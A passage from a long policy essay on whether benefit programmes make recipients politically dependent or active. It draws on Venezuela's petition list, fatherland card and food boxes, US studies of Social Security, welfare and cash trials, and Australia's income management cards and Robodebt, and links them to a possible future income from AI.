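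Even if all parties supported the payment, the one in office would decide when to raise it. Mexico partly dealt with this problem by forbidding Progresa to expand in the six months before an election. A universal payment has no new recipients to add, so the equivalent rule would have to fix the amount, or the formula for it, well before the vote. Brazil had a law restricting new benefits in election years, but in 2022 Congress got around it by amending the constitution to declare a state of emergency. The Senate approved the amendment by 72 votes to 1. The opposition thought the increase would help Bolsonaro, but few of its senators would vote against money for the poor three months before an election.

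## Venezuela: benefits tied to political loyalty

The Brazilian and Mexican programmes may have won votes, but they involved no threats. Venezuela's government has distributed food through local activists who know their neighbours' politics, and has hinted that it will reward people for voting. But the strongest evidence that it punished opponents concerns jobs rather than benefits, and comes from more than a decade before it introduced a digital card for paying people.

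### How clientelism works

Clientelism requires that people need a benefit, and that whoever controls it can observe or guess their politics and exclude them. The threat of exclusion means little to a family that can easily do without the benefit. It also fails if the party cannot tell its supporters from its opponents, or if officials must pay everyone on a list.

*Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) describes voters answering to a party for how they vote, the reverse of how democracy is supposed to work. A secret ballot ought to prevent this, because people can accept a bag of food and then vote for someone else. Using evidence from Argentina, Stokes argues that parties try to get round the secret ballot through their ties to voters' friends and neighbours. A party worker cannot see a neighbour's ballot, but can notice who goes to rallies and guess how they voted.

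The threat of losing benefits may change how people vote even if the party can only guess unreliably at their votes. Suppose a family receives food worth $300 a year and would lose it for four years if the party learned that they had voted for the opposition. If the party has a one in ten chance of finding out, that vote has an expected cost of $120. A well-paid family might take the risk, but a family that could not otherwise eat probably would not. People also have a reason to attend the party's rallies, however they vote.

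A party can also pay for behaviour it can check. Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter's *Varieties of Clientelism* distinguishes buying votes from buying turnout, where a party pays its own supporters to vote, and from buying abstention, where it pays opponents to stay at home. Ballot secrecy affects which of these a party prefers, because even when votes are secret, anyone outside a polling station can see who goes in.

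### The petition against Chávez

In 2002 and 2003, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The signatures were not secret, and Chávez warned on television that each signer's name would be "registered for history". A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." The third petition forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59%.

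Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, had published the signers' names on his website, saying that people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. After the vote, a computer program called Maisanta spread through the public sector. Officials could type in someone's identity number and see whether that person had signed the third petition, where they lived and which of several government social programmes they took part in.

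*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the signers to people in Venezuela's national household surveys and compared how signers and non-signers fared before and after the government distributed the list. Signers' earnings fell by 5% relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

An earlier version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), describes the method in more detail. Matching people by birth date, sex and district produced a sample of 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5% more than non-signers. This lead held roughly steady until 2004 and shrank in 2005. People who had signed the third petition lost about 9%, while those who had signed only the first two, and so were not listed as signers in Maisanta, lost nothing. Signers also became less likely to work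 for the state and more likely to work informally.

Non-signers in the same occupations and industries saw no clear fall in earnings, which counts against the explanation that the kinds of work opponents did had become less well paid. Signers of the third petition had already lost about 3% in 2003 and 2004, before Maisanta spread widely, so the timing is a little less clear than the main result suggests. Still, the difference between the petitions is hard to explain unless someone was using the list.

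The study does not show who punished the signers, or how often. In a 2008 survey of 1,248 people, 13% had changed jobs since 2002, and about a tenth of those (some 17 people) said politics was part of the reason. Most signers were able to keep working, though sometimes in worse jobs, because the state was not the only employer.

### The fatherland card and the food boxes

In 2017 the government hired ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, to build a database and a mobile payment system for a new identity card, the *carnet de la patria* or "fatherland card". The work was part of a $70 million programme to strengthen "national security", according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2018). Anthony Daquin, a former government adviser, told Reuters that officials had wanted "citizen control". The state telecommunications company, Cantv, was to manage the database, according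 to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*.

According to Caracas Chronicles' summary of the Reuters findings, *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), the card's database holds people's family details, incomes, property, medical histories, state benefits and political party membership. The outlet is hostile to the government, as its headline suggests. But if the list is right, anyone with full access could look up a person's party and benefits together, much as officials could with Maisanta.

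The government uses the card's online platform, Patria, to pay cash bonuses. These bonuses now matter far more than the minimum wage, which is worth less than a dollar a month. The UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2026) describes an "Economic War Bonus" of $200 a month and a food voucher of $40. The government sets the amounts and can change them by announcement. People who live on the main bonus build up no pension entitlement from it.

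The government introduced food boxes in 2016, when falling oil revenue meant it could no longer afford to hold prices down for everyone. Francisco Rodríguez (2024) explains in *How Clientelism Works* that local committees, known by the Spanish initials CLAP, sell the boxes at a subsidised price. Organisations allied with the government appoint five of the nine members of each committee. A neighbourhood coordinator then delivers the boxes to at most 15 families and collects the money. The coordinators cannot see how those families vote, but they belong to the same organisations that mobilise people for government rallies, so they have a good idea of who attends.

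During the 2018 presidential campaign, President Nicolás Maduro told a rally "You give, I give" and suggested a prize for cardholders who voted. Government supporters set up "red points" near polling stations, where cardholders could register after voting. The OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* says that the red points were thought to be used to check whether cardholders had voted. Francisco Rodríguez notes that Maduro backed away from the promised prize, which would have been illegal, but that the government routinely handed out food at these points on election days.

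Checking in at a red point showed that someone had voted, but not for whom. Because the main opposition coalition was boycotting elections in 2018, however, staying at home could look like an act of opposition.

### Exclusion and the fear of exclusion

There is good evidence that some committees favoured government supporters. Francisco Rodríguez quotes a committee member who said that when there was not enough food, it should go to people who supported the president: "Those people who are against, well then they shouldn't ask for the bags". A Caracas resident said a group of neighbours stopped receiving boxes after opposition legislators visited them. The programme's national coordinator called the accusation of political bias "a complete lie".

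Nobody has reliably measured how common such exclusion was. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that some people had to state their party affiliation on forms for subsidised food, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Delcy Rodríguez Condemns Political Pressure Through Food*. Human Rights Watch said it could not verify every allegation or determine how widespread discrimination was. The clearest recent cases again concern jobs. OHCHR documented four public employees who lost their jobs after the 2024 presidential election, allegedly because of their views on the result.

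Committees cannot usually have excluded opponents outright. Surveys in 2022 found that the food boxes reached about 90% of households, while the governing coalition had won only 46% of the vote in the November 2021 regional elections. Most people who voted against the government must therefore have lived in homes that received at least some food. But only between a third and a half of households received a box every month, so committees had many opportunities to make people wait.

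Simply comparing how many supporters and opponents receive boxes is also misleading. Francisco Rodríguez points out that supporters lose nothing by accepting food from a party they already like, while some opponents may refuse it. Supporters could therefore be over-represented among recipients even if the committees offered boxes to everyone.

To get around this problem, Rodríguez studied an unexpected election in Barinas, Chávez's home state. The opposition appeared to have won the governorship there in November 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled the election and ordered another for January 2022. He used a survey of 2,500 heads of household to compare food deliveries in Barinas with those in neighbouring Apure, which had no second election. The campaign seems to have brought more food to Barinas, although the estimate for the average number of boxes is uncertain. The increase was about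 26% larger for people who had voted for third parties than for those who had voted for the governing party.

In Barinas, the government seems to have used extra food to try to win over voters rather than to reward its most loyal supporters. The opposition still won the second election by 14 points. People who received more boxes were somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but the link was no longer statistically significant when Rodríguez controlled for differences between municipalities.

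Fear of exclusion can spread much further than exclusion, since people may keep quiet after hearing that a neighbour lost food. Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018) quotes critics who saw the card as a way to make people dependent and obedient. Their reactions show that some people were alarmed, but not how many changed their behaviour. In the Barinas survey, respondents from Barinas were no more likely than those from Apure to say that access to food boxes depended on politics, even though they had just been through another campaign.

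### The card and the boxes since 2025

US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to the United States, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. Food boxes had already stopped arriving in some places by then. In February, residents of Caracas and the state of Miranda said they had received none for five months, according to OHCHR. In June, El Carabobeño's *Fin del CLAP dejó a jefes de calle sin el chantaje* (2026) described the programme as over in practice, though no decree had ended it. According to its headline, local coordinators had lost the "blackmail" of food and now faced their neighbours' rejection. If that is accurate, some people had probably cooperated for the food rather than out of loyalty.

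By contrast, *Plan alimentario beneficia a más de 4 millones de familias en 2026* (2026), published that month in the pro-government newspaper CiudadCCS, reported that the government's food plan had reached more than four million families that year. Both accounts could be true, since CiudadCCS was describing food distributed through markets. In October, Delcy Rodríguez told a UN food forum that food should never be an instrument of political pressure, and later that month she ordered the committees to reach four million families, according to La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez activa plan "Venezuela Alimenta" para alcanzar el hambre cero* (2026).

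The card's payment system has continued with little interruption. Lugo (2026) reported for state radio, in *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026*, that the government used Patria to register families affected by earthquakes in June 2026 and pay them a bonus. A system that can reach millions of people quickly is valuable after a disaster, even if a government might also use it for other purposes.

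In December 2026 the opposition leader María Corina Machado proposed replacing the food boxes with cash transfers to the most vulnerable households, according to Runrun.es' *Transferencias para hogares vulnerables, eliminación de los CLAP* (2026). Direct payments would bypass the neighbourhood coordinators, but officials would still have to decide which households were vulnerable.

### How much the card explains

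Political control in Venezuela predates the fatherland card, so the card cannot be its main cause. Officials had the petition list in 2004. In *Clientelism and Social Funds*, Penfold-Becerra (2007) found that political considerations also influenced how Chávez's government distributed money for social programmes. Even after the card was introduced, families could receive food boxes without registering for it.

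The collapse of the economy had left many families unable to live on what they earned. When people are poor enough, even a fairly cheap benefit can give a government considerable power over them. Oil income had let the government build up its programmes without relying mainly on taxpayers, but the government did not need to be rich to use food politically. The food boxes cost $854 million in 2021, only about 8% of central government spending.

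The courts offered little protection. Of the four dismissed employees whose cases OHCHR documented, three were still waiting for the labour inspectorate and one had a case under appeal. The supreme court had annulled an election after the opposition candidate came out ahead, so it was unlikely to intervene for families who did not receive their food boxes.

Because these conditions coincided, the Venezuelan case cannot show what the same card would do in a country with independent courts and plenty of jobs. The card probably made people easier to monitor by putting information about their politics and their benefits in one place. This would help a government that already wanted to discriminate, but such a government could also do so with a list of names and help from some neighbours.

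### What a universal payment would change

A universal payment would mainly weaken local officials' power to exclude people. Committee members could justify favouring government supporters because there was not enough food for everyone. If the law promised each adult the same amount and the money went straight to their account, no local official would have to choose between families. The government could still exclude people by breaking the law or by changing who qualified, as Kuwait has done by revoking citizenship.

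A universal payment would also give officials less reason to collect information about recipients. They would need to know that someone was alive and eligible, but not what the person earned or owned. A government could still learn about people's politics in other ways and combine the records, as the makers of Maisanta did when they added social programme data to a list of voters.

The need for the benefit would remain, and it would be greater for people without wages than it was for most of those who signed the petition. An experiment in Brazil suggests that reducing this need makes people less dependent on politicians. Bobonis and colleagues (2017) studied a programme that built water cisterns for randomly chosen households in drought-prone areas. People with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favours and were less likely to vote for the incumbent mayor. They were still making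 fewer requests a year after the election campaign. Politicians could not easily take a cistern back, just as Uganda's government could not stop the earnings from its one-off grants.

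## The United States: which benefit programmes make recipients politically active

People who depend on government payments can still be politically active. Older Americans rely heavily on a public pension and vote more than any other age group, while poor parents who receive family aid vote less than similar parents who don't. Political scientists study such differences as policy feedback, the effect of a programme on the political behaviour of the people it serves.

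Programmes can give people resources, such as money, free time and better health, that make it easier to take part in politics. They can also teach people how government treats them. Someone whose pension arrives reliably every month may conclude that officials keep their promises, while someone who has to plead with a caseworker may decide it is safer to keep quiet. People also want to keep their benefits, which gives them a reason to follow politics.

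### Social Security and older voters

Social Security, the federal pension, gets most of its money from a tax on wages. Congress sets the benefit formula, and the government pays retired people directly, whatever their other income. No caseworker decides whether a pensioner deserves the money.

In the 1950s, when Social Security pensions were small and many older people had none, older Americans took part in politics less than younger ones. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, reports that by 1996 people aged 65 and over were 7% more likely to vote than those aged 35 to 64, and 27% more likely than adults under 35. Retirement could explain some of this, since older people reported over 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49.

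Campbell compared older people with different incomes. Richer Americans usually take part more in almost every kind of political activity, but poorer pensioners have more to lose if Social Security is cut. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got over 80% of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18%. A 1990 survey asked 235 older people in households receiving Social Security whether they had contacted an official to complain about their payments, and those with higher incomes were less likely to have done so. People with moderate incomes were the most likely to vote or donate to a campaign with Social Security in mind.

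Nearly all older Americans receive Social Security, so these results can't be due to politically active people choosing to join the programme. The evidence is still thin. Complaints were rare even among the poorest, whose estimated chance of having made one was at most about 6%, and poorer pensioners may have complained more because they had more trouble with their payments. The voting question was whether people had considered a candidate's position on Social Security, and a yes does not show that the programme led them to vote.

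Political parties and lobbying groups probably also helped to make older people politically active. Campbell found that parties contacted poor older people about as often as rich ones, but among younger adults they mostly contacted the rich. Half of older people belonged to AARP, a lobbying group for the over-50s.

### Veterans and the GI Bill

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans of the Second World War to go to college or learn a trade, and 7.8 million of them did, about half of those who returned. In *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, Mettler (2002) used a 1998 postal survey to compare veterans who had used this benefit with veterans who had not. The users had belonged to 50% more civic associations and been more active in politics, according to Mettler's summary, *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*. Mettler argues that education gave the veterans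 useful skills, and that a generous programme that treated them with respect made them want to give something back.

A review in the conservative Claremont Review of Books, *No Soldier Left Behind*, argues that military service made these men good citizens and that the GI Bill was only a tool they used afterwards. Wilson and Ruger (2020), in *Military Service, Combat Experience, and Civic Participation*, criticise Mettler for having no data on men who never served. In their own national survey, veterans joined more groups than other men, largely regardless of education.

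However, military service cannot easily explain a gap between two groups of veterans. The bigger problem is that veterans chose whether to use the benefit, and those who went back to school may have been more ambitious or sociable to begin with. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the war's veterans had died by 1998, and the survivors had to remember what they had done decades earlier.

Even if Mettler is right, the GI Bill is weak evidence about people who depend on next month's payment, because, like Uganda's business grants, it gave recipients something that officials could not easily take back.

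### Family aid and disability insurance

Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, compared two programmes that pay people monthly. Disability insurance goes to people who worked and paid into Social Security before becoming unable to work. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) went to poor families, mostly single mothers, whose caseworkers had wide discretion.

Mothers on AFDC tended to learn that speaking up was useless or might bring trouble, while people on disability insurance were more likely to think the agency would listen. Soss argues that both groups treated the agency as evidence of how government works in general. A mother who had given up arguing with her caseworker would see little point in contacting a politician either.

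Soss's interviews show how people reasoned, but his sample was small and local, and the two groups differed before they claimed benefits. People on disability insurance had worked for years, which may have given them more confidence in dealing with officials. But Borus interviewed people on disability benefits in the Chicago area and found that they often could not understand how officials reached decisions, and feared losing support they relied on.

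Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009) tested the argument in *From Policy to Polity* using data on 7,529 parents of young children in large American cities. By then, Congress had replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which added work requirements and time limits and let states decide how harshly to punish people who broke the rules. Bruch and colleagues compared parents who received TANF with parents who did not, adjusting for income, education, criminal convictions, drug and alcohol abuse and other hardships that might keep someone from voting.

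TANF recipients had 13% lower odds of having voted, but the gap varied widely between states. In states with strict rules, their odds were 22% lower, so if 45% of a group would otherwise have voted, about 39% did. Their odds of belonging to a civic group, such as a union or a church group, were 31% lower. In states with lenient rules, recipients were about as active as other parents. The size of the benefit did not explain the difference between states.

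Two other programmes for the poor had different results. Parents with a child in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents seats on local councils, had 23% higher odds of belonging to a civic group. Public housing, where officials mostly apply fixed rules and have little contact with tenants, made no detectable difference to membership.

The Head Start result is easy to doubt because parents who enrol a child may already be more likely to join groups. Selection is a weaker objection to the comparison between strict and lenient states. Bruch and colleagues think strict rules would deter the least confident applicants, which should have made the remaining recipients more active, not less. But strict rules may also push out the people who can most easily find work and leave those with the most severe problems. Another weakness is that the survey measured voting in November 2000 but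 counted aid that some parents may first have received after that election.

Dave and colleagues found that the welfare reforms of the 1990s, which aimed to move people off cash aid, raised turnout among low-income women in presidential elections. Leaving family aid may have made women more willing to vote, as Soss would expect, or the new requirements may have encouraged them to vote, as defenders of strict rules had predicted.

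Means-testing does not always make staff suspicious of claimants. Barnes, Michener and Rains (2023) interviewed 83 recipients and 35 staff in three programmes for people with low incomes. Staff who handled food benefits and health insurance felt pressure to process cases quickly and without errors, and several distrusted what claimants told them. Staff of a nutrition programme for mothers and small children said the programme encouraged personal contact.

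The findings about strict states, if they are right, support part of the fear about AI income. The people officials could most easily punish were the ones who withdrew from politics, even though nobody had threatened them over how they voted.

### The Oregon health insurance lottery

In 2008 Oregon had about 10,000 places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and a waiting list of roughly 90,000. The state held a lottery for the right to apply. Winners and losers differed only by chance, so comparing them avoids the selection problem in the studies of veterans and parents.

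Baicker and Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, matched 74,922 people on the list for Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery to voting records. In that November's presidential election, about 34% of the lottery's losers voted, and turnout among winners was 0.7 percentage points higher. Many winners never applied or did not qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 27 percentage points. Dividing the turnout difference by this increase in coverage, they estimate that Medicaid itself raised turnout by about 2.5 points.

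That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but meets it once Baicker and Finkelstein account for whether people had voted before. Almost all of the increase was among men, whose turnout rose by 5.4 points. There was no sign of an increase in 2010, but the estimate for that year is very imprecise.

Medicaid had reduced people's medical debts and depression, and either change might have made voting easier. Federal law also requires public assistance offices to offer voter registration forms, so some winners may have voted simply because someone handed them a form.

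The national expansion of Medicaid in 2014 seems to have had a similarly brief effect. Haselswerdt found that turnout in that year's congressional elections rose more where enrolment grew more. Clinton and Sances also found an increase in turnout in 2014 but no increase in 2016, although voter registration remained higher. Some of the extra voters may not have been recipients, since a study described by Fox Business (2018) attributed the rise partly to a backlash among people who opposed the expansion.

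Baicker and Finkelstein find it puzzling that the effect faded, since people kept their insurance and voting is supposed to be habit-forming. Perhaps people soon take a benefit for granted and become active again only when they might lose it. Older Americans wrote many more letters to politicians in the 1980s, when their Social Security pensions and public health insurance (Medicare) were under threat.

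### $1,000 a month for three years

The best test of what money alone does to people's politics is a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The trial ran from 2020 to 2023 (The 19th, 2024). Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, tax-free and without conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Most participants lived in Illinois or Texas.

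Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found that the trial's cash transfers had no effect on political participation or engagement. They could check official records of registration and turnout instead of relying on what people said about voting. Their plan for the trial's political analysis, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, also set out how they would test for effects, which left less room to pick convenient results.

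The trial detected no effect on turnout, and it was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the usual turnout gap between people whose incomes differ by this much. A smaller effect is still possible, but richer people probably vote more mainly for reasons other than the money itself, such as education or the people they spend time with.

The payments also left party loyalty, most policy views, trust in government and support for democracy unchanged. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost every recipient interviewed said the money had not changed how much they took part in politics. People who avoided politics blamed its hostility, or said they lacked the time and energy for it. One woman did start going to political events, but this was because of a friend she had met while volunteering at a clinic.

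The few exceptions were small. Recipients felt warmer towards their own racial group and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. They also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that the money put people in a better mood, which affected how they felt about other things. If so, a government could gain a little goodwill from an income that a company paid.

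The trial is strong evidence against the idea that cash by itself makes people politically active. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent public income. Recipients knew the money would end after three years and no election could extend it, so voting could not protect it. Because the payer was private, they learned nothing from the payments about how government treats people. They also had no caseworker to fear. And since the $12,000 a year added to their other income, most would not have depended on it as completely as people without wages would depend on AI income.

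A longer-lasting payment had a similar result for adults. In western North Carolina, some families began to receive a share of a casino's profits in the 1990s. Parents voted no more often than before, but children from the poorest families voted more often once they grew up, an effect that a three-year trial would have been too short to detect.

### The 2005 plan to privatise Social Security

In 2005 President George W. Bush, newly re-elected, proposed that workers under 55 could put part of their Social Security tax into personal investment accounts, in return for a smaller traditional pension. His party controlled both houses of Congress, and he spent months promoting the plan around the country. AARP campaigned against it, public support fell, and neither house voted on it.

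Older people were among the strongest opponents of Bush's Social Security plan, even though he had promised that nothing would change for anyone aged 55 or over. Politicians from both parties already had good reason to be wary of changing the programme. In the 1998 congressional elections, 31% of older voters said in an exit poll that Social Security was the issue that mattered most to them, more than chose any other issue.

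Pensioners were only one reason the plan failed. Democrats were united against it and had enough Senate seats to block it. The government would also have had to borrow heavily, because money that went into workers' accounts could no longer pay current pensions. Congress has cut Social Security when it could avoid upsetting people near retirement. In 1983 it raised the retirement age, but only for people who were then 45 or younger. A government could cut an AI income in the same way, by paying less to people who were still children when the cut passed.

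A more basic objection to using Social Security as a model is that its recipients think they have earned it. President Franklin Roosevelt said that workers' contributions gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, though the Supreme Court later rejected the legal claim. Campbell notes that most Americans see the programme as insurance they have paid for, and so feel no shame in fighting for it. Veterans could make a similar argument about the GI Bill, but people who had never had a job could not make it about an income from AI.

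An older American programme suggests that people may not need an earned claim to become politically active. Old-Age Assistance, which began paying under federal rules in 1936, gave cash to poor elderly people after caseworkers investigated their lives. Its designers deliberately made it uncomfortable to receive because they feared it would become too popular. Yet Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* reports that where states raised the payments, turnout rose in counties with many older residents. An average increase of $84 a year per recipient added about 0.9 percentage points to turnout. Extending the programme to more people had no clear effect.

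This is encouraging, but the figures are for whole counties, and some of the extra voters may have been the recipients' adult children. Many of the recipients had also worked most of their lives, so they may have felt they deserved the money even though they had not paid into a fund for it.

In the OpenResearch trial, Broockman and colleagues found some evidence that people who received $1,000 a month came to see work as more important, and even as something the government should require of people who claim benefits. This is a reason to take the objection seriously. The first people to live on AI income would mostly have worked and paid taxes, so they could defend their payments much as pensioners do. Their grandchildren, who might never have worked, would need a different argument, perhaps that the income is their share of something the public owns.

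## Australia: welfare payments that restrict what recipients can buy

A government can control people through their income without reducing it. Since 2007 Australia has paid some people the same benefits as everyone else but limited what they can buy with much of the money. The policy, called income management, began in remote Aboriginal communities. In July 2026 it still covered 33,069 people, 82% of them Indigenous (Markham and Klein 2026, *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022*).

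### The 2007 intervention

In June 2007, after an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children in the Northern Territory, John Howard's conservative government announced emergency measures there, including alcohol bans, more police and income management. Income management put half of each person's benefits into a separate account that they could use only for priorities such as food, rent, bills and clothing. The other half went into their bank account as before.

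The policy applied in 73 remote Aboriginal communities and ten town camps. Nearly everyone there who received a benefit had to take part, however well they managed their money. To make this legal, the government suspended the part of the Racial Discrimination Act that guarantees equality before the law. Residents then could not challenge the measures as racial discrimination (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2020, *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*).

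People had to meet an official to agree on how they would spend the restricted half. At first they could spend it only at a licensed local store, through store gift cards, or by having officials pay a landlord or utility company directly. The BasicsCard, a debit card that worked at approved shops, became available in September 2008. Officials exempted only 649 of the first 21,763 people, mostly because those people had moved away for good or had little connection to the community.

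### From the BasicsCard to the SmartCard

To restore the Racial Discrimination Act in 2010, a Labor government extended income management to the whole Northern Territory and chose participants by age, type of benefit and time on benefits instead of by community, but most participants were still Indigenous.

The Cashless Debit Card, which a conservative government introduced in 2016, was stricter. It restricted how recipients in the trial areas could spend 80% of their working-age benefits, blocking alcohol, gambling and cash withdrawals. The mining billionaire Andrew Forrest had proposed a similar card in a review for the government. ORIMA Research's *Cashless Debit Card Trial Final Evaluation Report* counted 2,141 participants in the first two areas in June 2017, a large majority of them Indigenous. The government later added the Goldfields in Western Australia and part of Queensland where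 most participants were not Indigenous.

*Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that before the 2022 election, Labor's spokeswoman Linda Burney said both the Cashless Debit Card and the BasicsCard "should be on a voluntary basis". Labor won and abolished the Cashless Debit Card, but kept compulsory income management in the Northern Territory. In 2023 it closed the BasicsCard scheme to new entrants and put them on "enhanced" income management instead, whose SmartCard uses the Cashless Debit Card's technology. The Labor MP Luke Gosling defended this change in parliament as "a modern financial experience".

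| Scheme | Years | Share withheld | Who had to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| First income management | 2007–2010 | 50% | Nearly all benefit recipients in the chosen Aboriginal communities |
| Later BasicsCard scheme | 2010 onwards, no new entrants since 2023 | Usually 50% | Mainly long-term working-age recipients in the Northern Territory |
| Cashless Debit Card | 2016–2022 | 80% in the trial areas | Working-age recipients in those areas |
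| SmartCard | 2023 onwards | Usually 50% | Mainly long-term working-age recipients in the Northern Territory |

### The rules in 2026

In the Northern Territory, people aged 15 to 24 must join enhanced Income Management after receiving certain benefits for three of the past six months. People from 25 to pension age must join after receiving them for more than 12 of the past 24 months. Services Australia's *Youth and long-term payment recipients* explains that the government then puts half of their regular payments, and the full amount of most lump sums, into a SmartCard account. Recipients cannot use the card to withdraw cash or buy alcohol, tobacco, gambling products, gift cards or prepaid cards, according to the Traditional Credit Union's *What is the SmartCard enhanced Income Management program?*.

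Officials can restrict a person's payments without showing that the person has misused money. The *Income Management data summary* (2026) lists 33,085 people on the two schemes in March 2026. Of these, 28,171 (85%) were on a scheme because of their age and how long they had received benefits, and only 2,586 had volunteered.

People usually leave the scheme when they stop claiming the benefit or reach pension age. Some remain on it even after moving out of the region. Officials can also exempt people, for example parents whose child takes part in an approved activity. In March 2026, 586 people on the SmartCard scheme had this exemption, and 408 of them were not Indigenous, although 79% of the scheme's participants were Indigenous. The reason for this gap is not clear from the figures, but parents in remote places may have fewer approved activities nearby or more trouble with the paperwork.

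In 2024, a parliamentary human rights committee with a Labor chair recommended that the government make the scheme voluntary. Instead, in June 2026, Social Services Minister Tanya Plibersek removed expiry dates that would have ended parts of it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor extends racist and failed compulsory income management indefinitely* (2026). In September, Labor and the conservative opposition voted down a Greens motion to cancel this change. Markham and Klein, who oppose compulsion, say parliament now does not have to revisit the matter until 2033.

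### What happened to babies and schoolchildren

The policy's designers hoped that families would spend more on food and that children would be healthier. The government introduced the policy community by community between September 2007 and October 2008, in an order that had little to do with how communities were faring, so researchers could compare communities that already had it with those that did not yet have it.

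Doyle and colleagues used this method to study 1,083 babies. In the published version of their study, babies were on average 85 grams lighter if the policy had reached their community before the last three months of pregnancy. Their risk of low birth weight was 3 percentage points higher; the rate in these communities had been about 14% the year before. Changes in mothers' smoking, drinking or access to care did not explain the result.

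Doyle and colleagues think the most likely cause is the disruption of the first months, when up to a third of recipients temporarily lost access to some of their money. The researchers also considered resentment at how the policy was imposed (University of Sydney, 2017).

School attendance fell too. Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities*, followed 9,162 students through daily records. Attendance had been about 63% and dropped by an average of 3 percentage points in the first five months, or roughly two and a half extra days of absence per student. It then returned to its earlier level but never rose above it. Attendance had already slipped a little before the policy began, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated drop by about 1 point.

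Both studies measure the effects of a badly managed introduction, so they cannot show that the cards still harm children today. They are strong evidence against the claim that the policy quickly helped children.

The restriction may have helped so little partly because most families already spent at least as much on essentials as it reserved for them. Suppose a family receives A$800 a fortnight and spends A$500 on food and rent. A rule that reserves A$400 for essentials limits where and how the family can pay, but doesn't change what it can afford. Cobb-Clark and colleagues estimate from a survey of similar households that only 13% to 20% spent less than half their income on essentials, though the survey left out very remote areas. Families who spent less than half could sometimes get round the rule by buying goods with the card and trading them for cash.

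### The case for the cards

Some local leaders wanted the Cashless Debit Card. In Ceduna, South Australia, the mayor and the heads of several Aboriginal communities signed an agreement with the government in 2015. A few years earlier, a coroner had examined the alcohol-related deaths of Aboriginal people sleeping rough there. In the East Kimberley, the Aboriginal leader Ian Trust defended the card as a way to protect children. Lawford Benning had also backed it but withdrew his support in 2017.

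Supporters of income management also point to "humbugging", when relatives put heavy pressure on someone to hand over money. A woman whose money is on a restricted card has an excuse to refuse. Humbugging is also an argument for making the card compulsory, since relatives could press her to leave a voluntary scheme. Cobb-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some Aboriginal people believed the policy had reduced humbugging, improved diets and helped them save. But a voluntary scheme that locked in people's money for a fixed period would meet much of this need. People who volunteer for the SmartCard must already stay on it for at least 13 weeks.

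Most of the evidence that the card worked comes from asking people what had changed. In ORIMA's final survey, 41% of participants who drank before the trial said they were drinking less. However, 32% said the card had made their lives worse, and 23% said it had made them better. In 2018 the national auditor criticised the government's monitoring and found it difficult to conclude whether social harm had fallen, partly because officials had not collected adequate data before introducing the card.

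The University of Adelaide's *Evaluation of the Cashless Debit Card in Ceduna, East Kimberley and Goldfields* (2021), which was meant to provide better evidence, found that about a quarter of surveyed participants said they were drinking less and about a fifth that they were gambling less. Many also described shame and a sense of unfairness. These reports may be accurate, but participants were looking back over a year or more and knew which answers the government hoped for. Some of the towns had also restricted alcohol sales, which could have reduced drinking without the card.

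The government introduced a bill to make the card permanent before it had the evaluation's findings. It received the A$2.5 million evaluation in late October 2020 but did not publish it until February 2021, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Long-awaited Cashless Debit Card evaluation made public* (2021). By then the Senate had agreed only to extend the trials by two years. In 2022 the auditor found that the department still had not shown that the card was meeting its aims.

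### Robodebt

During the first Cashless Debit Card trials, the government began using a computer system to accuse benefit recipients of owing it money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019 and affected people across the country.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while she claimed benefits. The system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work, and the government could demand that she repay benefits she was fully entitled to.

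She then had to prove the government wrong, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from an employer that had closed. If she did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system used the average. The government could recover the money from her current benefits or her tax refund, or send private debt collectors.

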